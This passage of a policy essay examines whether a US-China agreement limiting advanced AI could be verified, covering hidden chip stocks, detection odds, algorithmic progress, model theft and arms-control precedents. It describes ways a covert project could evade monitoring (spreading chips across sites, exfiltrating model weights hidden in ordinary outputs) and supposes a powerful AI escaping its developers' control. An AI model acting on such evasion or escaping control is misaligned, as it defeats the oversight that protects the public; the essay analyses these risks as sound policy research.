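| 500,000 | 200 years | 14 years |
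| 1.5 million | 67 years | 8 years |
| 3 million | 33 years | 6 years |

The AI Futures Project did not make these calculations, which consider only compute. But they show why the sixfold difference between the stocks matters. Under the square-root assumption, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would finish after the deal ends in 2040, while one with 1.5 million would finish before then.

A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* suggests another check, based on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a fictional American company used about 4 × 10^28 operations to develop a superintelligent system called Agent-5, with its chips running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. At that rate, 500,000 H100s could do the same computation in about eight and a half years, and 1.5 million could do it in under three. The check is weak because the number comes from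 a story whose company began with more compute and more researchers than a hidden project would have. Still, a decade looks safe only if the hidden stock of chips is near the lower end of the group's range or the project's disadvantages go well beyond compute.

The AI Futures Project calls the median hidden stock small only because it expects lawful compute to have grown so much by 2029. That stock would still put a covert project in the same class as a leading AI company of late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic probably had over 1 million.

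The right way to measure a hidden project depends on the danger. A country that wants to dominate its rivals has to outdo their lawful AI, so the project's share of all AI compute matters. If the danger is an AI that can design a new disease, or one that nobody can control, the project needs only enough compute to build it. More lawful compute elsewhere would not make that system harder to build, though it might help others defend themselves.

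### Ways to find it

A large hidden project would be easier to find at one site than spread across many. An H100 chip in a working data centre uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, comparable to the output of a large power station. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, which might cut this by half or more. Satellites could probably spot a single site of that size under construction. But if the project divided the H100s equally among 50 sites, each would need only 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Analysts would then have to work out which of a country's many apparent factories were really data centres.

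Dividing the project among distant sites also makes it harder to run, because the sites have to exchange data during training. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers were getting better at this, so the difficulty still hinders a cheater but is no longer a strong protection for the verifier.

Baker and colleagues describe six monitoring layers. Three are mainly useful at sites the verifier already knows about, since a cheater will not let inspectors install equipment in a secret building. Security features in chips could help find the building if they reported the chips' location, but older chips lack these features. The verifier depends mostly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence to find it, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear. MIRI's draft agreement relies on similar sources, along with chip records and inspections of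 suspicious sites.

The more people know about a hidden project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose 500 people know and each has a 0.3 per cent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 78 per cent a year. This falls to 14 per cent if only 50 people know, or if 500 know but careful selection and fear of punishment make each of them ten times less likely to talk. Nobody has measured these individual rates for a secret AI project, and an authoritarian state that takes secrecy seriously could plausibly achieve the lower one.

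Intelligence agencies might also notice when well-known AI researchers stop publishing, or intercept orders for unusual quantities of cooling equipment. A covert project could also run short of chips. One critic of Plan A argues that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and that a project cut off from new supplies would struggle to replace them. If half the chips failed every five years, a stock of 500,000 would fall to 125,000 after ten years, and the project would get only about 54 per cent of the computing it would have had without failures. That would seriously handicap a project expected to take a decade but have little effect on a fast one.

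The AI Futures Project thinks others would very likely discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even with existing methods, though it is more confident about detection with the tools it hopes to have by 2040. The critic who mentioned broken chips gives espionage alone an over 70 per cent chance of uncovering a covert project. Neither estimate is based on a record of past cases.

If the 70 per cent chance of detection applies to a project that takes ten years, it equals about 11 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of detecting the same project would be about 34 per cent if it took three and a half years. Anyone who quotes odds of detecting a covert project therefore also needs to estimate how long the project would take.

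### A much lower threshold

Plan A has no single compute threshold. Both governments would cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together, and a violator would need a great deal of hidden compute to get ahead. A much smaller hidden stock could be enough to violate MIRI's draft agreement, which has a limit of 10^24 operations.

The draft requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. To see how these numbers relate, take H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and compare the draft's limit with a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest known runs in 2025:

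| Hidden H100s | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 64 | 15 months | 620 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days |

(Less precise arithmetic can roughly double the speed of an H100, which would halve these times.)

The AI Futures Project considers 500,000 chips too few to win a race, but that many could break MIRI's limit within hours. The two groups differ because the AI Futures Project asks what would let a state overtake a huge lawful industry, while MIRI wants to stop AI development well short of anything that might be dangerous.

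One critic of the draft thought governments could leave groups of up to about 64 H100s unmonitored. He calculated that such a group would need about 50 years to train a model like the largest existing ones, even with algorithms ten times as efficient. The draft's defenders answered that most of the disagreement came from the size of training run each side wanted to prevent, which was about 5 × 10^26 operations for him and 10^24 for them. With tenfold better algorithms, 64 H100s could match a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 in about six weeks. The argument over 16 or 64 chips is therefore largely about which models are dangerous.

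The lower threshold is also far harder to verify. Sixteen H100s fit in a single cabinet and use about 22 kilowatts, less than a supermarket uses. Two or three people could run them, and no satellite could find them. It would be unreasonable to expect a verifier to find every such cabinet in China or the United States.

But one hidden cabinet would hardly matter, since it would take five years to complete a single run at the limit with current methods. A cheater would want at least several hundred chips, and the draft's low monitoring threshold makes it harder to collect them without breaking the rule many times. The threshold therefore works better as a safety margin than as a definition of a significant violation. A verifier with good odds of finding 1,000 hidden chips but poor odds of finding 16 might still be adequate, at least in the first years of an agreement.

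### Better algorithms

That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. A common estimate is that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. This estimate is very uncertain, and an agreement that restricted research might slow the decline.

Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10^29 operations to train with today's methods. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. To finish within a year, a project would need about 7.9 million H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The number falls as follows if algorithms improve:

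| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed today | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 million | 7.9 million | 7.9 million |
| 1.5 times | 7.9 million | 3.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 times | 7.9 million | 880,000 | 98,000 |
| 10 times | 7.9 million | 79,000 | 790 |

A hidden stock of 500,000 H100s could do the work in about 16 years if algorithms never improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the project could finish in three and a half years by waiting two and a half and then training for one. With a 1.5-fold yearly gain, the same approach would take just under eight years. A disagreement about algorithmic progress can therefore matter more than one about how many chips investigators would miss. If they missed half as many chips, a threefold yearly gain would make up for the project's smaller stock in less than eight months.

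By the same calculation, inspectors would have to look for smaller projects over time. With a threefold gain, 1,000 chips would be enough after about eight years, and with a gain of 1.5 times, after about 22. Alexander lists this among the reasons Plan A cannot pause AI indefinitely. Once a dangerous model can be trained on a university laboratory's equipment, too many people could be hiding one for any inspection system to cope.

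MIRI's limit would also permit more capable AI each year as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a lawful training run of just under 10^24 operations could match one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today, about half the size of the largest runs of 2025. Governments could lower the limit in step, but each cut would make smaller hidden stocks of chips significant. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training runs. This creates another verification problem, because a better algorithm can be short enough to write down in a notebook.

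Gains measured on lawful models may not all carry over to a covert project. Some methods save compute only in very large runs, and a hidden team might lack the staff or data to use others. But a single discovery could save more compute in a month than the average rate of progress would in a year. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* worries that a covert project could develop an architecture closer to the human brain and then scale it up to superintelligence. The reply is that leaps that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare, and that there is no obvious reason to expect more under Plan A.

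This is a fair answer about the past, but it is less reassuring about a world in which, by Alexander's account, millions to billions of AIs as able as the best human researchers are at work. Plan A would direct these AIs away from dangerous algorithms, though some of what they learned about making AI safe might also help someone make it more powerful.

### Leaks, theft and pauses

Plan A worsens the problem of algorithms by requiring AI companies to publish all their research. This is meant to let governments see what the companies are doing, but a covert project could read the same papers. The AI Futures Project says that algorithms spread to hidden projects while compute does not, so it wants lawful AI to improve mainly by using more chips, with little progress in algorithms.

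That would keep the most useful discoveries from the hidden project because no one would make them. But Larsen reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests studying a version of Plan A that restricts compute more and algorithms less, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. But that version would give hidden projects more new algorithms to copy and reduce the lawful frontier's lead in compute.

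A rule against research also cannot stop the covert team from doing its own, because its members have already broken the agreement and have no reason to respect a ban on particular algorithms. They would have to test their ideas on 500,000 chips while lawful researchers had 100 million, which should slow them down considerably. How much it slows them depends on whether the best ideas need large experiments, which may vary from idea to idea.

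A cheater who stole a finished model would not need to train one. If each copy ran on ten H100s (an invented figure), 500,000 H100s could run 50,000 copies. In Plan A, the most advanced lawful AIs eventually become as capable as the most brilliant people, so the hidden project could gain 50,000 such researchers at once, without the restrictions placed on the lawful ones. Counting chips would not reveal the theft, because the original model would still be in its data centre.

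The plan relies on security to prevent models from being stolen. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitored data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. If copying a two-terabyte model is to take 20 years, a data centre can send out no more than about 3 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of text. A data centre serving millions of customers would have to send far more than that. It would need another way to stop a thief from hiding pieces of the model in ordinary answers, or it would have to serve far fewer people than the hoped-for economic growth suggests.

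This kind of security also can't protect models copied before the deal. A covert project could start with the best stolen or publicly released model of 2029 and spend its compute on improving it. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants an agreement early, before AI systems can do most AI research. A hidden project that started with a model able to automate that research would be much more dangerous than one that had to build such a model first.

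The lawful frontier's lead may not last either. Plan A pauses lawful development in the mid-2030s, when AIs have reached the level of the best human experts, to give researchers time to learn how to control anything stronger. A covert project would have no reason to pause. If it was one year of frontier progress behind when the pause began, and improved at a tenth of the frontier's former speed, it would catch up after ten years and then move ahead. At a fifth of the frontier's former speed, it would catch up after five years.

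The AI Futures Project replies that by 2040 governments would be very confident that no such project existed, because they would have better lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets. Lie detectors could help if each side let the other question its officials and engineers. But rival governments would not trust any lie detector that exists today, and a state with something to hide would be the least willing to let foreigners question its staff.

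The reply also shifts the argument from how slow a covert project would be to how likely others are to find it. If the project would need 15 years, the pause can last a while even with poor detection, but if it would need only five, governments have to find it within about four years, before most of the new tools are ready.

Fear of AI might not stop a state from secretly building a dangerous system, though some critics think it would. They argue that a government frightened enough to accept Plan A would be too frightened to build such a system, and would expect an attack if anyone discovered it. But each side could still gain from a system slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed, and a leader who feared superintelligence might still think his own engineers could safely build a slightly more powerful one than the other side's.

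The same critics also question what a successful project could do with its AI, because turning a clever system into military power would usually require factories, robots and weapons, which other countries would see. This resembles Nitze's argument that the Soviet Union could not maintain a significant hidden missile force without testing and bases. The critics' argument is stronger in a world with few robots and little compute than under Plan A, where a hidden AI might help its owner seize large, lawful data centres and existing robot factories. It is also weaker for dangers that need no visible build-up, such as a cyberattack or a new pathogen. Finding the project may help prevent those only if it happens before training finishes.

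## Does advanced AI call for a stricter standard than nuclear arms?

No estimate for a hidden AI project puts the chance of detection near 100 per cent. American governments accepted similarly imperfect detection in nuclear treaties because they thought a violation small enough to escape notice would also be too small to matter. The case for a stricter standard is that an AI violation small enough to escape notice may still matter.

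Fifty hidden missiles matter little between countries that can already destroy each other's cities, and a country that discovers them can build more of its own. But a country that secretly got far ahead in AI might gain a decisive advantage and use it to stop others from catching up, even after they found out. On this view, even a small chance of undetected cheating is too high. The essay in War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

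Wiesner's warning about disarmament implies that the point about hidden missiles holds only for large arsenals. The case for a stricter standard therefore does not depend on AI being unique, but it does require that a successful covert project would become decisive before anyone could respond.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual reasoning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at least as good as the most competent people at all intellectual work. A country that controlled it could automate most labour, pull far ahead in wealth and technology, and turn that lead into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would let the winner completely dominate the losers.

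The political scientist James Fearon gives a military reason to doubt that advanced AI would let one country dominate a nuclear power, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He argues that an enormous AI-driven economy would not change that. The stronger country would still have to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

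Fearon considers both unlikely. A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the target has 200 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independent of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each launcher, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. The other side could overwhelm a missile shield with decoys or smuggle small nuclear weapons past it.

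This is a strong argument against expecting quick conquest, and it applies directly to an agreement between the United States and China. But the defence Fearon describes depends partly on having time to adapt. He expects a threatened state to hide its forces better and set up communications that no hacker can reach, and he admits that the speed of these changes could matter. A state that did not know about its rival's project might not start adapting. He also sets aside AI that could manipulate almost anyone, against which he sees no obvious defence.

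Governments may act on the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if Fearon is right. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Leaders who expect a rival's AI to neutralise their nuclear weapons will demand stricter verification than Fearon would, and may consider attacking first.

### How fast could AI speed up its own development?

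A decisive lead is most plausible if AI starts to improve AI, so that a small head start quickly becomes a large one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or chips. A covert project would face similar limits, because it has a fixed stock of chips and little hope of getting more.

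The calculation compares two effects of better algorithms. They make AI more capable, which helps researchers find further improvements, but those improvements also become harder to find. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that, to keep up that pace, each tripling of efficiency takes three times the research effort of the last. Each tripling of efficiency also adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. So progress accelerates by itself if seven more points make research more than three times as productive, which requires a gain of at least roughly 15 per cent per point.

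They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than one Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

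Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to 7 to 8 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure.

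The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and recent gains are probably larger than early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. In April, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Both companies sell AI and were describing their own products, but their results are still hard to dismiss as evidence of a trend.

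The evidence on the other side concerns what AI systems achieve alone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a common view that AI agents have so far made only the easy improvements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at a cost of very roughly $2,500 for each further percentage point. According to The Decoder, the AI agents added only a little. The test was hard because people had already made the easy improvements, but a covert project that started from the best published methods would face the same difficulty.

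A fixed stock of chips may also limit what better algorithms can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that most past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in very large training runs. In the most extreme case, capabilities stop rising some time after the stock of chips stops growing, however good the algorithms become. If that is even roughly right, a hidden project would stall while a lawful industry with more chips kept advancing.

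Even if AI progress does accelerate, the acceleration might be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much more slowly at running a factory or planning a military campaign. Fearon likewise expects delays between when an AI thinks of a weapon and when an army can use it. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous if it produced powerful cyberattacks.

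The evidence from 2026 therefore makes a sudden, decisive lead look possible but far from established. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Governments might also get little warning. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up, though growing difficulty can later end the process. In the same model, several organisations that share their discoveries can reach this point together when none could reach it alone. That offers some reassurance about an isolated project, but not about one that can read everyone else's papers.

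### An imperfect agreement or a race

Suppose that a decisive advantage is possible. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the other side will cheat during the life of an agreement, and a 50 per cent chance of detecting any cheating in time to stop it. The risk of cheating that is not detected in time is then 5 per cent. Assume, pessimistically, that every such project succeeds.

Compared with perfect compliance, a 5 per cent risk of permanent defeat looks terrible. But no government can choose perfect compliance by its rival, and without an agreement the rival could seek the same advantage openly. If an open race had a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the agreement would reduce the risk by three quarters. These numbers are all invented, so it is worth changing them:

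| Changed assumption | Risk with the agreement | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| Half of the detected projects succeed anyway | 7.5% | 20% |
| Nobody can detect cheating, but it remains as unlikely | 10% | 20% |
| Cheating is five times as likely | 25% | 20% |
| The 5 per cent risk recurs every year for five years | 23% | 20% |
| The race is much safer | 5% | 3% |

If cheating is unlikely for other reasons, the agreement is still better than the race even with no detection. But cheating is probably unlikely partly because the other side fears getting caught. If the chance of cheating rose above 20 per cent once nobody could detect it, the agreement would become worse than the race. In this example, verification is therefore more valuable for deterring cheating than for catching it.

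The length of the agreement can also reverse the result. Within five years, a 5 per cent risk that recurs every year accumulates to more than the assumed risk of the race. The comparison therefore has to use the same period for both risks.

The risk from an AI race is the hardest number to estimate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety, which is likely to lead to a crisis or worse. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greater danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's AI, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. A government that agreed with her would have less reason to accept an agreement that let some cheating go undetected.

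A country that expected to win the race might see only a 3 per cent chance of its rival winning, and so might prefer to race. War on the Rocks makes the related point that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to join even a monitoring scheme. But the leading country could also lose control of its own AI. If that risk were 10 per cent, the race would carry a 13 per cent risk of disaster, against 5 per cent for the agreement. The country should then race only if it considered defeat by its rival more than five times as bad as losing control.

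The table leaves out two considerations that make an agreement less attractive. Some dangers, such as an accident with a lawful system, would remain even if both sides complied, and a country that slowed its own AI under the agreement might be easier for a cheater to defeat. Fearon's argument against the race also applies to cheating, because if no AI lead is decisive, undetected cheating does less harm.

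A government could respond to the 5 per cent risk by demanding better verification. If the chance of cheating stayed the same, detection would have to rise from 50 to 90 per cent to reduce the risk to 1 per cent, and to 99 per cent to reduce it to 0.1 per cent. If no available system can do that, a government that insists on it will end up in the race, with whatever risk the race carries. Brundage therefore wants to reduce unaccounted-for computing power to "acceptable levels", and thinks it would be infeasible to check every minor AI system.

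This is a good reply to anyone who rejects an agreement merely because it is imperfect, but it does not make every agreement worth signing. A weak agreement could be worse than the race, as two rows of the table show. Governments can also reduce the harm from undetected cheating. If Fearon is right, better-protected submarines and communications would make a hidden AI project less decisive.

### A cheater who fears its own system

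The cheater's gain may be smaller than the argument for a stricter standard assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe advocates of a race as treating it like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | The other side complies | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We comply | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

(The numbers show what "we" get, and only their order matters.)

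Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing can harm the winner too. A powerful AI with the wrong goals could escape its developers' control, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop the project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. If these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, a country does best to comply when the other side complies, but still does best to race when the other side races. Each government would therefore want evidence that the other was complying, even if neither wanted to cheat.

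To see how large the danger has to be, suppose the leaders of a secret project think it has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, and consider that outcome four times as bad as success would be good. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4, which is zero, so any expected penalty for getting caught would deter them. If they put the chance of losing control at 5 per cent instead, the expected gain would still be three quarters of the gain from a perfectly safe project.

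A covert team would probably face more danger than a lawful one, because it could not ask outside experts to check its work. But its leaders might trust their own engineers to keep the AI safe. Fear of losing control is therefore a good reason to expect less cheating, but it does not justify accepting an agreement with almost no detection.

### Have more dangerous weapons had stricter verification?

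If danger alone led governments to demand strict verification, past treaties should show it. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, looks for this pattern in 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100 based on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors got, whether they were independent, whether inspections happened automatically, what the agreement said about national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covered. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most.

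Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones. But there were large exceptions:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored above the average for high-risk agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, yet its score was about a third of START's.

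Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand inspections and similar power to insist on them, but treaties among many countries had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting rules and inspections that follow an agreed trigger sooner than deep access to models and training data.

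This is an early result from a two-day research event, and the researchers chose the weights themselves, though they built a tool that lets anyone change them. The score also measures how much verification a treaty provides for, not how likely it is to detect cheating. Still, the exceptions are large enough to make it fairly safe to conclude that a weapon can be extremely dangerous without governments agreeing to inspect it closely, so the danger of AI would not by itself produce a strict inspection system.

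### A ban without inspectors

Governments can accept far weaker verification than the danger seems to require, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no standing system of inspections. One reason is that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, according to War on the Rocks, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary factories full of commercial secrets. Negotiations on an inspection system also failed because of disputes over those secrets, defensive research and export controls.

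Governments are still discussing the problem. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026), a working group of members of the Biological Weapons Convention has to make recommendations on seven topics, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five days of negotiation left, which the United Nations' *Session Program* scheduled for 7 to 11 December.

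CBW Events (2026), which reports on the talks, acknowledges that people often call the treaty weak but credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators feared. In the treaty's worst failure, the Soviet Union helped to create it and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

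The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale for many years, yet gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage. A state that uses a contagious disease as a weapon may infect its own people, and an attack on a nuclear power could bring nuclear retaliation. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it had already decided it could manage without them whatever the Soviet Union did.

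A ban on dangerous AI could work with verification as weak as the biological weapons ban's if governments came to see such AI as they see biological weapons, as a danger to its owner that would gain them little. If they thought it could give them lasting dominance, the biological ban would be a poor model, because a violation as large as the Soviet one might then be impossible to reverse by the time anyone admitted it.

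## Why do governments tolerate different amounts of undetected cheating?

For half a century, governments have accepted a biological weapons ban that has no inspectors, but the US Senate rejected a nuclear test ban that had a worldwide monitoring network. The danger of a weapon and the odds of detection therefore explain only part of how much undetected cheating a government will accept. Much of the rest depends on factors such as its lead over its rival, the secrets it wants to protect and the people at home whose approval it needs.

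### Control first or disarmament first

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. An international authority would take charge of all atomic energy, and the United States would hand over its own programme in stages, as the authority's controls began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban the weapons and then work out how to make sure everyone obeyed.

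Krass, in his SIPRI chapter on the politics of verification, believes that both sides were sincere. Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, and the Soviets thought inspection without disarmament was spying. But each plan also suited the government that proposed it, which wanted the other to bear the risk during the transition. Only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1946. Baruch's plan would have let it keep them while inspectors examined the Soviet Union, and Gromyko's would have made it give them up before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

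The dispute returned in 1961, when the two countries agreed on principles for general disarmament. John McCloy, an adviser to Kennedy, insisted that inspectors check the forces each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, accepted strict control of disarmament but opposed "control over armaments". McCloy had the better technical argument, because an inspector who watches a country scrap 100 bombers still doesn't know whether it has 200 left or 2,000. But Zorin had reason to worry, since anyone who counts the remaining bombers also learns where they are. Governments could have the same argument about AI if one let inspectors watch it dismantle some chips but not count the rest.

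Governments also made some demands they expected the other side to refuse. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT, recalled that Nixon told him to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. In a count that Krass cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals and six of nine Soviet ones included some intrusive inspection. The Soviet Union therefore did not reject inspection outright, but it is impossible to tell from the count how many of these offers either side meant seriously.

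### Being ahead or behind

A country in the lead has more to lose from an agreement, but it also has more time to discover cheating before it loses its lead. Suppose two countries stop developing AI when one is two years ahead, and a cheater can secretly advance at half the normal speed. If the trailing country cheats, it needs four years to catch up. With a 20 per cent chance of detection each year, the leader has a 59 per cent chance of finding out before then. If the leader cheats, its advantage grows from the first day, so the same inspections protect the trailing country less well.

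Inspection can even make the weaker side less safe. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory and the two governments would exchange blueprints of their military establishments. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights could have reassured them. But the United States already had enough weapons to attack the Soviet nuclear forces. It mainly lacked accurate information about where to aim them, which Open Skies would have supplied. Krass thinks the Soviet Union, as the weaker country, was bound to refuse while relations were so hostile.

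China is behind America in AI and has an estimated one-seventh of its computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Experts disagree about whether being behind makes China want an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the American defence think tank NIPP, argue that China wants arms control because it is behind, and because it could cheat while American companies obeyed the rules. But Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Beijing sees arms talks as one cause of the Soviet Union's decline.

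Recent events fit Zhao's account better. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Chinese state media described the proposal as a ploy to hold China back. A government eager for limits would probably have welcomed at least part of the idea. But Amodei had also proposed blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China, which gave Beijing a separate reason to object.

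President Trump rejected the slowdown too, because "whoever wins AI wins". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead, partly so that it has more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. A bigger lead would let the United States tolerate more undetected cheating, but it would also make an agreement that preserved the gap less attractive to China.

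### The capacity to respond

A government that can respond quickly to a violation needs less warning. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that the United States kept its weapons laboratories strong, continued testing underground and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. These preparations reduced what the Soviet Union could gain from a sudden violation, so the military could accept a treaty it would otherwise have opposed.

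For AI, a country's ability to respond to cheating would depend heavily on its computing power. If the one-seventh estimate is right, a training run that would occupy all of America's chips for a month would occupy all of China's for seven months. China would therefore need much earlier warning of American cheating than the United States would need of Chinese cheating, unless it could respond another way, such as by sabotage. A country would also need people ready to put its chips to use. A company that had kept its researchers together during a pause could probably restart within weeks, while one that had let them go might need a year to hire replacements.

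### What a government can see for itself

In 1955 the United States wanted to fly over Soviet territory because it knew so little about what was there. By 1972 it had satellites, and it signed the first SALT agreements even though they didn't provide for inspectors. Better intelligence was one reason, and without it no president could have told the Senate that the agreements were verifiable.

No government has a comparable view of its rival's AI. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that no technology yet exists to confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

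A government must also be able to interpret what it sees. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in AI safety, along with new technical networks, but finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The United States began to build a classified evaluation process in June 2026, but it is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies want to run it. A government that cannot tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one will want more access to reach the same confidence as one that can.

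### Open and closed societies

An open society is easier for its rivals to monitor. During the Cold War, Soviet analysts could read American congressional hearings and trade magazines, while American analysts often had to work from photographs and intercepted signals. The United States therefore needed inspections more than the Soviet Union did.

Dodge and Hochberg expect courts and regulators to make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. The German comparison fits their argument poorly, because Germany was a democracy in the 1920s and still cheated. But its openness mattered, because a former head of government could describe the cheating in parliament.

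The difference in openness is also smaller for AI than it was for missiles. Edouard Harris, Jeremie's brother and co-founder, recalls that leading American laboratories still published their research in 2020, including the scaling laws that let outsiders predict how models would improve with size. They now publish much less. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

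The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms. Neither Chinese nor American rules give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model, though Amodei has proposed such access for American companies. Outsiders would therefore struggle to learn enough about training in either country from public sources.

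### When inspection looks like espionage

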